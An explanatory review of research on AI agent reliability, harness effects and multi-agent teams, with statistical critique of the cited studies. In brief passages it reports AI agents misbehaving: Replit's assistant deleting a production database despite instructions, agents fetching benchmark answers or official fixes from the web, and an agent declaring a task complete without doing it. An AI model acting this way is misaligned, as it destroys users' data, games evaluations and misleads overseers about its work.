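On GAIA, GPT-5.5 was nearly twice as accurate as GPT-5.2 but hardly more consistent. Claude 3 Haiku scored much higher than either for consistency, mainly because it failed so often. An agent with accuracy a has a consistency score of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.55 at Haiku's accuracy of 12.9%. Rabanser and colleagues find that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. That may be right, but frequent failure probably explains part of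 the pattern.

The τ-bench figures fit three runs per task better than the five given in the paper, because 16, 47 and 62 successes in 78 runs give exactly the three accuracies. If each task was run three times, the consistency scores mean that Claude 3 Haiku both succeeded and failed on seven of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. A difference of one or two tasks could easily be chance. Still, GPT-5.5, the most recent of the three models, had mixed results on about a fifth of the tasks, even though the faulty tasks had already been removed.

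Older consistency figures for this project are not comparable with these. *New Paper*, the team's announcement of an earlier version, reported a range of 30% to 75%, but its formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results. The corrected scores, averaged over both benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87.

Agents also varied between runs in how they went about a task. Consistency scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order. Rabanser and colleagues infer that agents choose similar actions from run to run but plan them less stably. Some gap is unavoidable, since runs with the same sequence of actions must also have the same mix, but not vice versa. An unstable order makes an agent harder to audit even when it reaches the right result.

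### Rewording did more damage than broken tools

When tools failed, 12 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for robustness. Scores varied more when the instructions were reworded, from 0.76 to 0.96 over both benchmarks and as low as 0.66 on GAIA. GPT-5.2 scored 0.73 on GAIA, meaning its accuracy fell from 33% to about 24% when the same questions were worded more casually. Customers with the same complaint rarely use the same words, so this sensitivity would be hard to tell from randomness.

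Rabanser and colleagues call the pattern counterintuitive, but the fault test may have been mild. In their published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success, so only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of faults remain. Since faults affect 20% of calls, the agent would see only about 2% of calls fail. In the text, however, they attribute the retries to the agent. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, much of the recovery came from the software around the model.

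The rewording test, by contrast, could make agents look more sensitive than they are, because some rewordings may have lost a detail that the agent needed. GPT-4o was told to preserve all the information in each task, but the only filter described in the appendix removes formatting debris and very short versions. GPT-5.5's 0.91 on GAIA suggests that newer models handle rewording better, and Rabanser and colleagues see modest improvements among the latest models generally.

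### Confidence and rule violations

Calibration has clearly improved. Early models often expressed high confidence in work that was wrong, while the confidence of recent models is much closer to their true success rates. On τ-bench, the calibration score rose from 0.329 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.890 for GPT-5.5.

Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on GAIA, at 79.2%, had a discrimination score of 0.57, barely better than guessing. An agent like that can estimate roughly how often it fails, but not on which tasks. Its average confidence would seem trustworthy, but the shop couldn't rely on it to pick out the few refunds that staff should check.

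Rule violations fell steeply. Assuming each model had 78 runs on τ-bench, the compliance scores imply that Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 50 of them, GPT-5.2 in four and GPT-5.5 in five. The gap between the oldest model and the other two is far too large to be due to chance, though it depends on GPT-4o's judgement of what counts as a violation. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for all the models.

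GPT-5.5's remaining violations averaged slightly above medium severity. Its score for harm severity was 0.40, which corresponds to an average weight of 0.6 on a scale where a medium violation counts 0.5 and a severe one counts 1. In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues think that tests like theirs could have revealed this weakness before release. That is plausible, but they made this judgement in hindsight and did not run the tests on Replit's system.

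### One harness per benchmark

Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. τ-bench's airline agent works with a fixed list of tools and a written policy, while the GAIA agent can browse the web and write its own code. Rabanser and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that τ-bench's greater structure may make consistent behaviour easier, which would support the view that known tools make agents more dependable. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty, harness and scoring, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of structure. A test that could would run the same model on the same tasks with two different sets of tools.

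Rabanser and colleagues used a single harness for each benchmark, which is the study's main limitation for anyone deciding how to build an agent. The results compare models inside the same software, but they can't show whether different software would have made any of the models steadier. The researchers acknowledge that other harnesses could produce qualitatively different results.

Their repairs suggest that the harness matters. While preparing the final version, they found that the GAIA agent had failed every task involving an Excel spreadsheet because the harness lacked the software to open the files. Scored on outcomes alone, these would have counted as perfectly consistent failures by the model. The agent could also reach a file containing the correct answers, and in many cases it went straight to a website that listed them. Blocking access to the answers and adding the missing software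 changed what the agent could do without changing the model.

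## What the software around a single model adds

The GAIA agent that couldn't open Excel files had a capable model but a faulty harness. Most harness faults are harder to spot. The harness does several jobs on every turn the model takes, and a weakness in any of them can look like a mistake by the model.

### What the harness does on each turn

At the start of a turn, the harness assembles the context, which is the text the model reads. Part of this text is fixed and consists of instructions and tool definitions. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured the fixed part in three harnesses for coding agents and found 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. The harness sends the fixed part again at every step, so long instructions cost money throughout a run, but short ones may omit something the model needs.

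The tool definitions determine which tool calls the model can make. mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line. The other two add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, which can catch a malformed edit before it damages anything.

When the model responds, the harness looks for a tool call in the text and runs it. This fails if the response hits a length limit before it completes a tool call. Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. Liu and Han counted 34 OpenCode attempts with Qwen3.8-27B that ended at the length limit, and 33 of them failed.

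The harness then adds the tool's output to the history. A good error message gives the model a chance to correct itself, though the model may not take it. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do. One agent requested the same company filing more than ten times. Each time it got a reply that the file was unavailable, with a suggestion to list the available filings. It never listed them, and eventually declared the task complete.

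An agent's history grows as it works, and a model can only read a limited amount of text at once. mini-SWE-agent doesn't trim its history, and with Qwen3.8-27B the history exceeded the limit on 11 of 45 hard tasks. Claude Code and OpenCode shorten older material, and each lost at most one task to the limit. They still failed most of those 11 tasks, so the advantage was smaller than the difference in those counts. Trimming can also delete a requirement that the model needs later.

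Finally, the harness controls when the run ends. Many harnesses stop as soon as the model reports that it has finished, which is risky with small models. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, describe a harness that first checks the working folder and doesn't let the run end if, for example, a required file is missing. When they turned off five of its six completion checks and repeated 18 tasks three times each, the average score fell by 0.152 on a 0-to-1 scale (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instruction into the prompt didn't close the gap. Wang and Huang were testing their own product, but this experiment changed only the checks, so it is better evidence than their comparisons with rival harnesses.

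### Differences of 20 points or more

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) collects several of the very large harness effects reported in the older literature. On the hard tasks of CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, GPT-4o solved 21.5% in a harness written for the benchmark and 6.7% in AutoGPT, a general-purpose one. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, GPT-4 solved 2.7% in an early harness built around document retrieval and 28.3% in a later one. These results are dated because the models were much weaker than current ones and some early harnesses lacked features that developers now take for granted.

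A more recent example from the same collection is weaker evidence because it used only 50 tasks. On SWE-Bench Mobile, Claude Opus 4.5 solved one task (2%) with the OpenCode harness and six (12%) with Cursor, which Gertler and colleagues describe as a sixfold difference.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a more careful study. Starace published the hypotheses in advance, then ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. In the first harness, the model alternated between reasoning and acting in a plain loop. In the second, the same model planned, acted and rated its own progress in three separate roles. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan before using any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% in the harness with three roles.

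The 28-point gap excludes runs broken by a software bug at the model's provider, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14 points. The bug occurred when fetching a web page failed, so the excluded runs may have been harder than average, and the real gap probably lies between 14 and 28 points. The plain loop also had a web browser where the others had web search, and it had no text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with the plain loop therefore mix the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. The two planning harnesses had identical tools and, in the statistical model, helped Opus by almost the same amount, so much of the 28 points may have come from the tools. The structure of the loop did seem to matter for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which scored 86% on the harder questions when it planned everything first and 75% with the three roles.

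ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, published an even larger difference in September 2026. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent has to discover by playing. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so an agent can build on what it has already worked out about a game's rules instead of relying only on its notes.

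TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the Standard run also used the maximum setting for how much the model reasons before it acts, while the adapter run used a lower one. Even so, the adapter run scored higher, and it cost about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard run. With reasoning set to none, the adapter run still scored 96.7%.

OpenAI had found something similar in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores as 7.8% in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's. That would be nearly a fivefold rise, while OpenAI claims a threefold one, so the two scores probably come from different sets of tasks. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that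 general-purpose settings available to every customer are acceptable, but harnesses built for the benchmark are not. On that view, a score of 99.9% is a legitimate result for Astra together with its adapter, but it is not comparable with another model's score in the Standard harness.

### Comparing a harness with itself

Suppose the online shop tries two harnesses with the same model on the same cases, and one scores 4 points higher. Running either harness twice might have produced the same difference. To find out, the shop needs a rerun control, which means repeating a run with nothing changed. If the gap between harnesses is no larger than the gap between reruns, the shop has no evidence that the choice of harness matters.

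Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between reruns. They ran each combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software bugs. The best and worst of ten runs with the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't help. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text and then produced different solutions.

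An agent's average success rate can also stay steady across runs while the tasks it solves change. In *SWE-agent* (2024), an agent using GPT-4 solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of SWE-bench Lite in each of six runs with the same setup. It solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run, so it often solved different tasks from one run to the next.

The number of runs needed for a fair comparison depends on the size of the effect. If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of σ, then detecting a true difference of δ four times in five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about

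n = 2 (2.8 σ / δ)²

runs of each harness. With σ at 1.5 points, which is typical of these agents, a difference of 2 points takes nine runs and a difference of 1 point takes 36. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) quotes the same two numbers from the analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues. Many published comparisons use one run.

A few harness effects are far too large to be explained by rerun noise. In the data from Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in a minimal harness and 34.9% in a more elaborate one. Its worst of ten runs in the minimal harness scored 61.8%, while its best of ten in the elaborate one scored 37.0%. Qwen3-32B, however, did better in the elaborate harness, scoring 22.3% against 16.4% in the minimal one at temperature zero.

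Liu and Han built their whole study around the rerun control. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and reran every model in at least one of them. They paid particular attention to the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that human annotators had rated hardest. These are some of the results, with one number for each run:

| Hard tasks solved, out of 45 | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
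|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

No harness consistently performs best. Across all seven models, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of the hard tasks, the same share as rerunning them with nothing changed. Changing the model altered 26%.

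The 13% also indicates how little a single run on 45 tasks can reveal. If two identical runs disagree on a share f of N tasks, then chance alone gives the difference between their scores a standard deviation of

√(f / N)

which here is √(0.13/45), or 5.4 points. An advantage of five points on these tasks is therefore quite ordinary for two runs of the same agent.

Larger samples help, but a single run can still mislead. On 445 easier tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points. Over both runs combined, the difference shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

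Liu and Han did find real effects for particular pairs of model and harness. OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it cut responses short, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A company that relied on either result could easily choose the wrong harness for a different model.

Flaws in SWE-bench Verified weaken this evidence. OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It audited tasks that models often failed and found that many had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. Both faults could hide real differences between harnesses, because a faulty test rejects a correct solution whichever harness is used, and a model that has memorised a solution can succeed with almost any harness. Liu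 and Han blocked internet access after noticing that the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix in 71% of early attempts, but blocking access doesn't remove solutions that a model has already memorised.

On another benchmark, with 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks, the three harnesses scored within 2 points of each other. On a benchmark of 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. Both tests used only one model.

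Lau and colleagues found a similar result with investment-banking work, where the grader gives each task a percentage score based on more than a hundred criteria. They ran three harnesses three times each. With Claude Opus 4.6, the harnesses averaged 52.9%, 53.0% and 53.2%. With GPT-5.2, the averages ranged from 54.5% to 56.7%, and the slowest harness took nearly twice as long per task as the fastest. But telling the agent more about banking conventions and the expected format significantly improved its scores, so the information in the context seems to have mattered more than the choice among these harnesses.

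Cost varied more than success in Liu and Han's study as well. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode, but its success rate was not detectably higher. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, in which token use nearly doubled but scores did not improve significantly.

These findings are compatible with the large effects. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent all give a model a working command line and a full record of what it has done, at least until that record gets too long. The largest gaps tend to appear where one harness doesn't give the model something basic, such as Astra's earlier reasoning. Engineering beyond these basics seems to add much less on average, although Devstral-2 shows that a model can do badly even in a harness with many features.

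### Which parts of a harness help

Comparing whole products can't show which part made the difference. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) started from mini-SWE-agent and added one module at a time. It tested Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from scratch. The agent can run the original program to see how it behaves, and is scored on how many tests its version passes. The basic harness scored 42.88 with Qwen and 45.14 with DeepSeek.

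| Added to the basic harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Compression of the history | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All modules together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Subagents are agents that the main agent calls as tools. The successful ones studied the original program's behaviour, compared it with the new version's and reviewed the result before submission. Another set, with general roles such as architecture design and code generation, lowered both DeepSeek's and Qwen's scores. A to-do list for planning helped both models slightly. Written guides that the agent could load when needed helped DeepSeek more than Qwen.

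Hu and colleagues attribute the damage from compression to lost detail, because an agent rebuilding a program needs to retain exact requirements for a long time. That is plausible, but compression also made the agents stop much sooner. Qwen's average number of steps fell from 104 to 62 and DeepSeek's from 142 to 54, so some of the damage may have come from the agents doing less work.

The better harness also changed how the agents investigated. When rebuilding the data-processing program jq, the basic agent queried the original 133 times, and its version passed 25% of the tests. With all modules, the agent made 43 queries, and its version passed 68%. For a calendar program, the basic agent stopped after three queries and its version passed 62%, while the agent with all modules made 45 queries and its version passed 75%. Hu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they are weak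 evidence of how often such improvements happen.

The study reports one score for each combination of model and modules. The larger effects go in the same direction for both models, which makes them fairly believable, but a rerun could easily change the smaller ones. The best subagents were also designed with ProgramBench in mind. A shop couldn't assume that adding subagents to its refund agent would help, or that compressing a short conversation about a kettle would do harm.

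### Whether stronger models still need a harness

A model always needs some software to run its tool calls. Some evidence suggests that the quality of that software matters less with a better model, but the question is still open. In the public results for SWE-bench Verified, Hu and colleagues found that OpenHands, an elaborate harness, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. In their own tests on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a different set of software problems, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. If reruns disagreed on 13% of these tasks too, each lead would have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so this narrowing could be chance.

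The DeepSeek models followed a different pattern. OpenCode hardly helped the weakest one, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to the strongest, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't make use of a complex harness and a strong one can often manage without it. On the open-ended tasks in ProgramBench, however, only the latest and strongest model in each family consistently did better with OpenCode.

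Starace had predicted in advance that stronger models would depend less on the harness. These are the gaps between the best and worst harness for each model, without the runs that the bug broke:

| Gap in percentage points | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
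| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The prediction holds for the three Claude models on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. Counting the broken runs as failures changes the Claude gaps on the harder questions to 20, 10 and 14 points, which is still not a steady decline. GPT-5.5 depended little on the harness at either level, so a model's family may matter as much as its strength.

Training is one possible reason. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on the records of one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while models without that training varied far less. A developer can therefore make a model both more capable and more dependent on a particular harness.

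Very small models probably gain the most from a good harness. With a model of about two billion parameters, Wang and Huang's harness scored 0.821 and the best of three others scored 0.271. In most of the failures, the agents did very little work. In the other harnesses, 53 of the 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although they had at least an hour and a half. Strong models seldom need to be told to continue, and they can work around missing features. Liu and Han tested Claude Opus 5 on 45 hard tasks with three versions of Claude Code: one without the file-editing tools, one without the command line, and a release from a year earlier. With each version, the number of tasks it solved was within one of its usual number.

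Astra is among the strongest models anyone has tested, yet it gained 37 points from a harness that preserved its reasoning. When its reasoning wasn't preserved, it could partly compensate by writing notes, but a model can't recover information that the software has discarded.

A harness that raises a model's average success rate doesn't necessarily make it consistent. In the harness that suited it, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks on an average run. Over five attempts at each task in that harness, it solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time, so it solved about 27% of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others.

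## Several specialised agents compared with one general agent

A good harness can make one general model much more useful, but the shop could also divide the work among several agents with narrower jobs. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) points out that in most such systems, all the agents run on the same model and differ only in their prompts, their tools and their place in the workflow. Whether dividing the work helps is therefore a separate question from whether using different models helps.

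### How a team of agents divides a task

Suppose the online shop wants to know why returns of its kettle have doubled. An orchestrator splits the problem among three agents. One reads the complaints, another examines the delivery records, and a third compares production batches. Each sends back a summary, and the orchestrator merges the summaries into an answer.

The three agents can work at the same time, and each has its own context, so thousands of complaints don't take up space needed for the batch comparison. The orchestrator can also have an agent that hasn't seen the earlier reasoning check the conclusion. This check is less independent if both agents run on the same model, because they may make the same mistakes.

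Information gets lost in the summaries. The first agent might report that most kettles arrived cracked, but leave out that nearly all of those customers live in the north. The second might report that deliveries were on time, but leave out that a new courier took over the northern routes. Each detail seems minor on its own. The orchestrator never sees either one, whereas a single agent that had read everything could have connected them.

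Agents also use tokens to coordinate, and they use more as the team grows. If every agent can write to every other, n agents have n(n − 1)/2 possible channels, so three agents have 3 and ten have 45. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, compare this with firms, which gain from specialisation as they grow but spend more on communication and management. In their example of medical systems, designers can give each agent either a field of knowledge, as in a panel of specialists, or a step in a standard procedure. Dividing the work by steps makes faults easier to trace because the work follows a predictable path.

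### Results on six benchmarks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled comparison. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements on six benchmarks, with the same tools and task prompts throughout. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations.

| Arrangement | How it works | Average turns |
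|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One loop does everything | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and software joins their outputs without comparing them | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate for three rounds | 26.1 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds and checks their work | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | As centralised, but the agents also exchange some messages directly | 44.3 |

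The results differed enormously between benchmarks. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
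| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The centralised team raised the success rate on financial research from 34.9% to 63.1%, while the independent team lowered it on PlanCraft from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all benchmarks and team arrangements was −0.3%, which is a poor predictor of the change on any particular task.

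Kim and colleagues examined records of the runs to explain the two extremes. A question about a merger splits naturally into news coverage, company filings and effects on operations. A single agent worked through these in turn and made little progress on any of them, whereas a team could pursue all three at once. The independent team, whose members never communicated, also improved by 57%, so much of the gain probably came from searching more widely rather than from coordination.

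PlanCraft tasks don't split this way. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone onto the crafting grid and crafted the item in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the crafting job was necessary. The shop's refund is more like the wall task than the merger, because the agent must look up the order before it can apply the 30-day rule.

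The smaller differences are much less certain. For SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each combination of model and arrangement ran on only 20 tasks, so its score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The hybrid team's 2.1% loss on SWE-bench Verified amounts to about two tasks out of 160.

Kim and colleagues say they gave all the arrangements equal computation budgets, but some of their figures are hard to reconcile with this. Their appendix limits a single agent to 10 iterations. The decentralised team has three agents, three rounds and three iterations per round, which makes 27, and the centralised team can reach 45, not counting the orchestrator. In their summary of the arrangements, the centralised team has almost the same average success rate as the single agent (46.3% and 46.6%) but fewer than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so it must have used about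 three times as many tokens.

If the teams did get more computation, their losses on PlanCraft look worse. Their gains on financial research also look less impressive, since a single agent allowed three times as many steps might have closed some of the gap. But each team member had only three iterations per round, which may have interrupted tasks that needed a longer unbroken sequence of steps.

### The 45% threshold

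Kim and colleagues suggest choosing between one agent and a team based on how often a single agent succeeds. They find that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because the team has fewer failures left to correct but the same coordination overhead.

The number comes from a regression, an equation fitted to all 260 results. In simplified form, the part that matters here is

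change in performance = (0.040 − 0.236 b) × a

where a stands for the number of agents (on a logarithmic scale) and b for the single agent's success rate. Both are in standard deviations from their averages. Adding agents stops helping when the bracket reaches zero, at b = 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%.

Neither coefficient is known well enough to make this a precise threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even with the other coefficient held fixed, the break-even point could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The 0.236 has a p-value of 0.004 if the 260 results are treated as independent. But they come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark resemble one another, so they contain much less information than 260 unrelated results would.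 When Kim and colleagues adjusted for this, the p-value rose to 0.105, which is not significant by the usual standard.

They nevertheless call the saturation effect their most robust finding and cite a p-value of 0.004, which remains significant after the adjustment. But that p-value is for a different term, the single agent's success rate by itself. Its positive coefficient means that all arrangements tend to do better on tasks that a single agent does well, which is unsurprising and doesn't show that teams stop helping above 45%.

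The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. On Workbench, however, the decentralised team gained slightly even though the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The centralised team's result on Terminal-Bench shows that a low single-agent success rate doesn't guarantee a gain either. Whether the task splits into separate parts seems to be a better guide than that rate.

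The full equation has 20 parameters and explains 37.3% of the variation in results it was not fitted to (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler version, which uses only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36.0%. The detailed measurements of messages, overhead and errors therefore add about one percentage point. The full equation also has the worst AIC (a score that penalises extra parameters) of the four versions that Kim and colleagues compared.

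The equation is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting success rates. It identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations from the same benchmarks, compared with 20% for guessing. But when Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the equation predicted that the hybrid team would be best for each model and was wrong all three times.

Results for those newer models also suggest that better models don't always make teams unnecessary. GPT-5.2 improved only from 45% to 48% with its best team, but Gemini 3 Pro improved from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. All three have the same score on the study's general capability index. How much a team helped depended on how well the model did this particular job alone, and the index didn't capture that difference.

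### How errors spread inside a team

The study used the tokens in its records to estimate how much extra work arose from coordination failures between agents. It reported this as error amplification, which was 17.2 times for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. The figure for independent agents therefore does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

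The effect on final answers was far smaller. In the same summary, independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The centralised team's ratio was almost exactly 1. Central checking does seem better than simply joining the outputs together, but on average the centralised team failed about as often as a single agent.

In the regression, error amplification had no significant effect on its own (p = 0.658) or in interaction with the number of tools, but its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant. These results are weak evidence because Kim and colleagues assigned each arrangement one amplification figure and used it for every benchmark. With only five values, the regression can hardly separate error amplification from other differences between the arrangements.

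Counts of specific mistakes are easier to interpret. Agents sometimes failed to use information they had already established. The rate of these omissions was 8.3% for centralised teams, compared with 24.1% for independent teams and 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. The centralised rate is surprisingly low for a design that passes everything through messages, and Kim and colleagues attribute it to the orchestrator combining the findings. But misread messages, conflicting assignments and mismatched records occurred at a rate of 12.4% in the hybrid team, compared with 1.8% in the centralised team.

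These categories build on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), in which Cemri and colleagues identified 14 ways that teams of agents go wrong. Their agreement score was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so the categories are reasonably clear. Kim and colleagues group the failures under three headings:

- **Specification failures** come from the way someone set up the task or the roles. The shop might tell its refund agent to settle complaints quickly without telling it about the $100 limit.
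- **Misalignment between agents** arises when they work from different information or assumptions. The delivery agent might count 30 days from dispatch while the refund agent counts from arrival.
- **Verification failures** occur when the team doesn't check its result properly. The orchestrator might tell the customer that her money is on its way without confirming that the payment went through.

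A team of agents can fail in the same ways as a single agent, such as by receiving poor instructions or skipping a check, and it can also fail through misalignment between agents. A team is therefore more reliable only if it prevents enough of the single-agent failures to make up for those caused by misalignment.

### When one conversation can replace a team

If every agent in a workflow runs on the same model, a single agent could play each role in turn. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* proves that the single agent and the workflow would then produce the same distribution of complete runs. At each step, the workflow selects a role and sends the model that role's instructions and the history so far. If the single agent sends the model the same text at the same step, the probabilities for what comes next are the same. The two distributions therefore match after the first step,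 and if they match up to any given step, they also match after the next one.

The proof needs three conditions besides the shared model. A tool must always give the same result for the same input. The choice of the next role must depend only on the visible history and the tools' results. Both systems must pick tokens in the same way, either deterministically or with the same random numbers. It also assumes that every role sees the whole history, whereas many teams deliberately give each agent only part of it.

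A single conversation should also take less computation. A model's KV cache stores intermediate results for text it has already read, and the model can reuse them as long as the earlier text doesn't change. Suppose a history starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 500 before each of three further steps. Four separate agents would process 1,000 + 1,500 + 2,000 + 2,500 = 7,000 tokens of input. In a single conversation with the cache, the model would process each token only once, 2,500 in all.

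The researchers tested this with AFlow, which designs workflows automatically. They used GPT-4o mini to run each workflow both as separate agents and as one conversation. Scores are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Separate agents | One conversation | Change in estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 | 91.1 | $0.198 to $0.198 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8 | 78.8 | $0.393 to $0.283 |
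| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | $1.134 to $0.697 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.8 | $2.343 to $2.039 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | $1.438 to $0.530 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | $0.771 to $0.345 |

The single agent, using one conversation, did about as well as the separate agents on code and somewhat worse on most other tasks. Its loss of 3.7 points on HotpotQA is far larger than the variation between runs. One possible reason is that the experiment didn't quite follow the proof. The single agent kept everything in its context, including the instructions for earlier roles, so its input differed from theirs.

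The savings are also less certain than they appear in the table, because the researchers couldn't observe the cache on OpenAI's servers and estimated the cost as though reuse were perfect. When they ran the open model Qwen-3 8B on their own system, a single conversation took 53.5 seconds per problem, only slightly less than the 55.0 seconds for separate agents. With a shorter workflow, the single conversation took slightly longer than separate agents. Simplifying the workflow saved more. The researchers' design program, which favours fewer agents with fuller instructions, scored 73.5 on HotpotQA for $0.278.

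Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, arrives at similar conditions in a different way. A single agent can replace a team if the team's members use the same model, share one history and can take turns without losing information. A writer and a critic who alternate meet these conditions, as does a router that passes work to specialists. Agents that keep private information or work in isolation do not meet them.

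In Li's tests, GPT-4o mini performed all the roles in a single call and used 54% fewer tokens on average than the team. With the single call, accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on mathematics and rose from 84% to 88% on HotpotQA. Both tests were probably small, since every score is a multiple of 2%, so these differences may be only one or two questions. Both versions scored 100% on the coding test, but Li checked only that the code had valid syntax.

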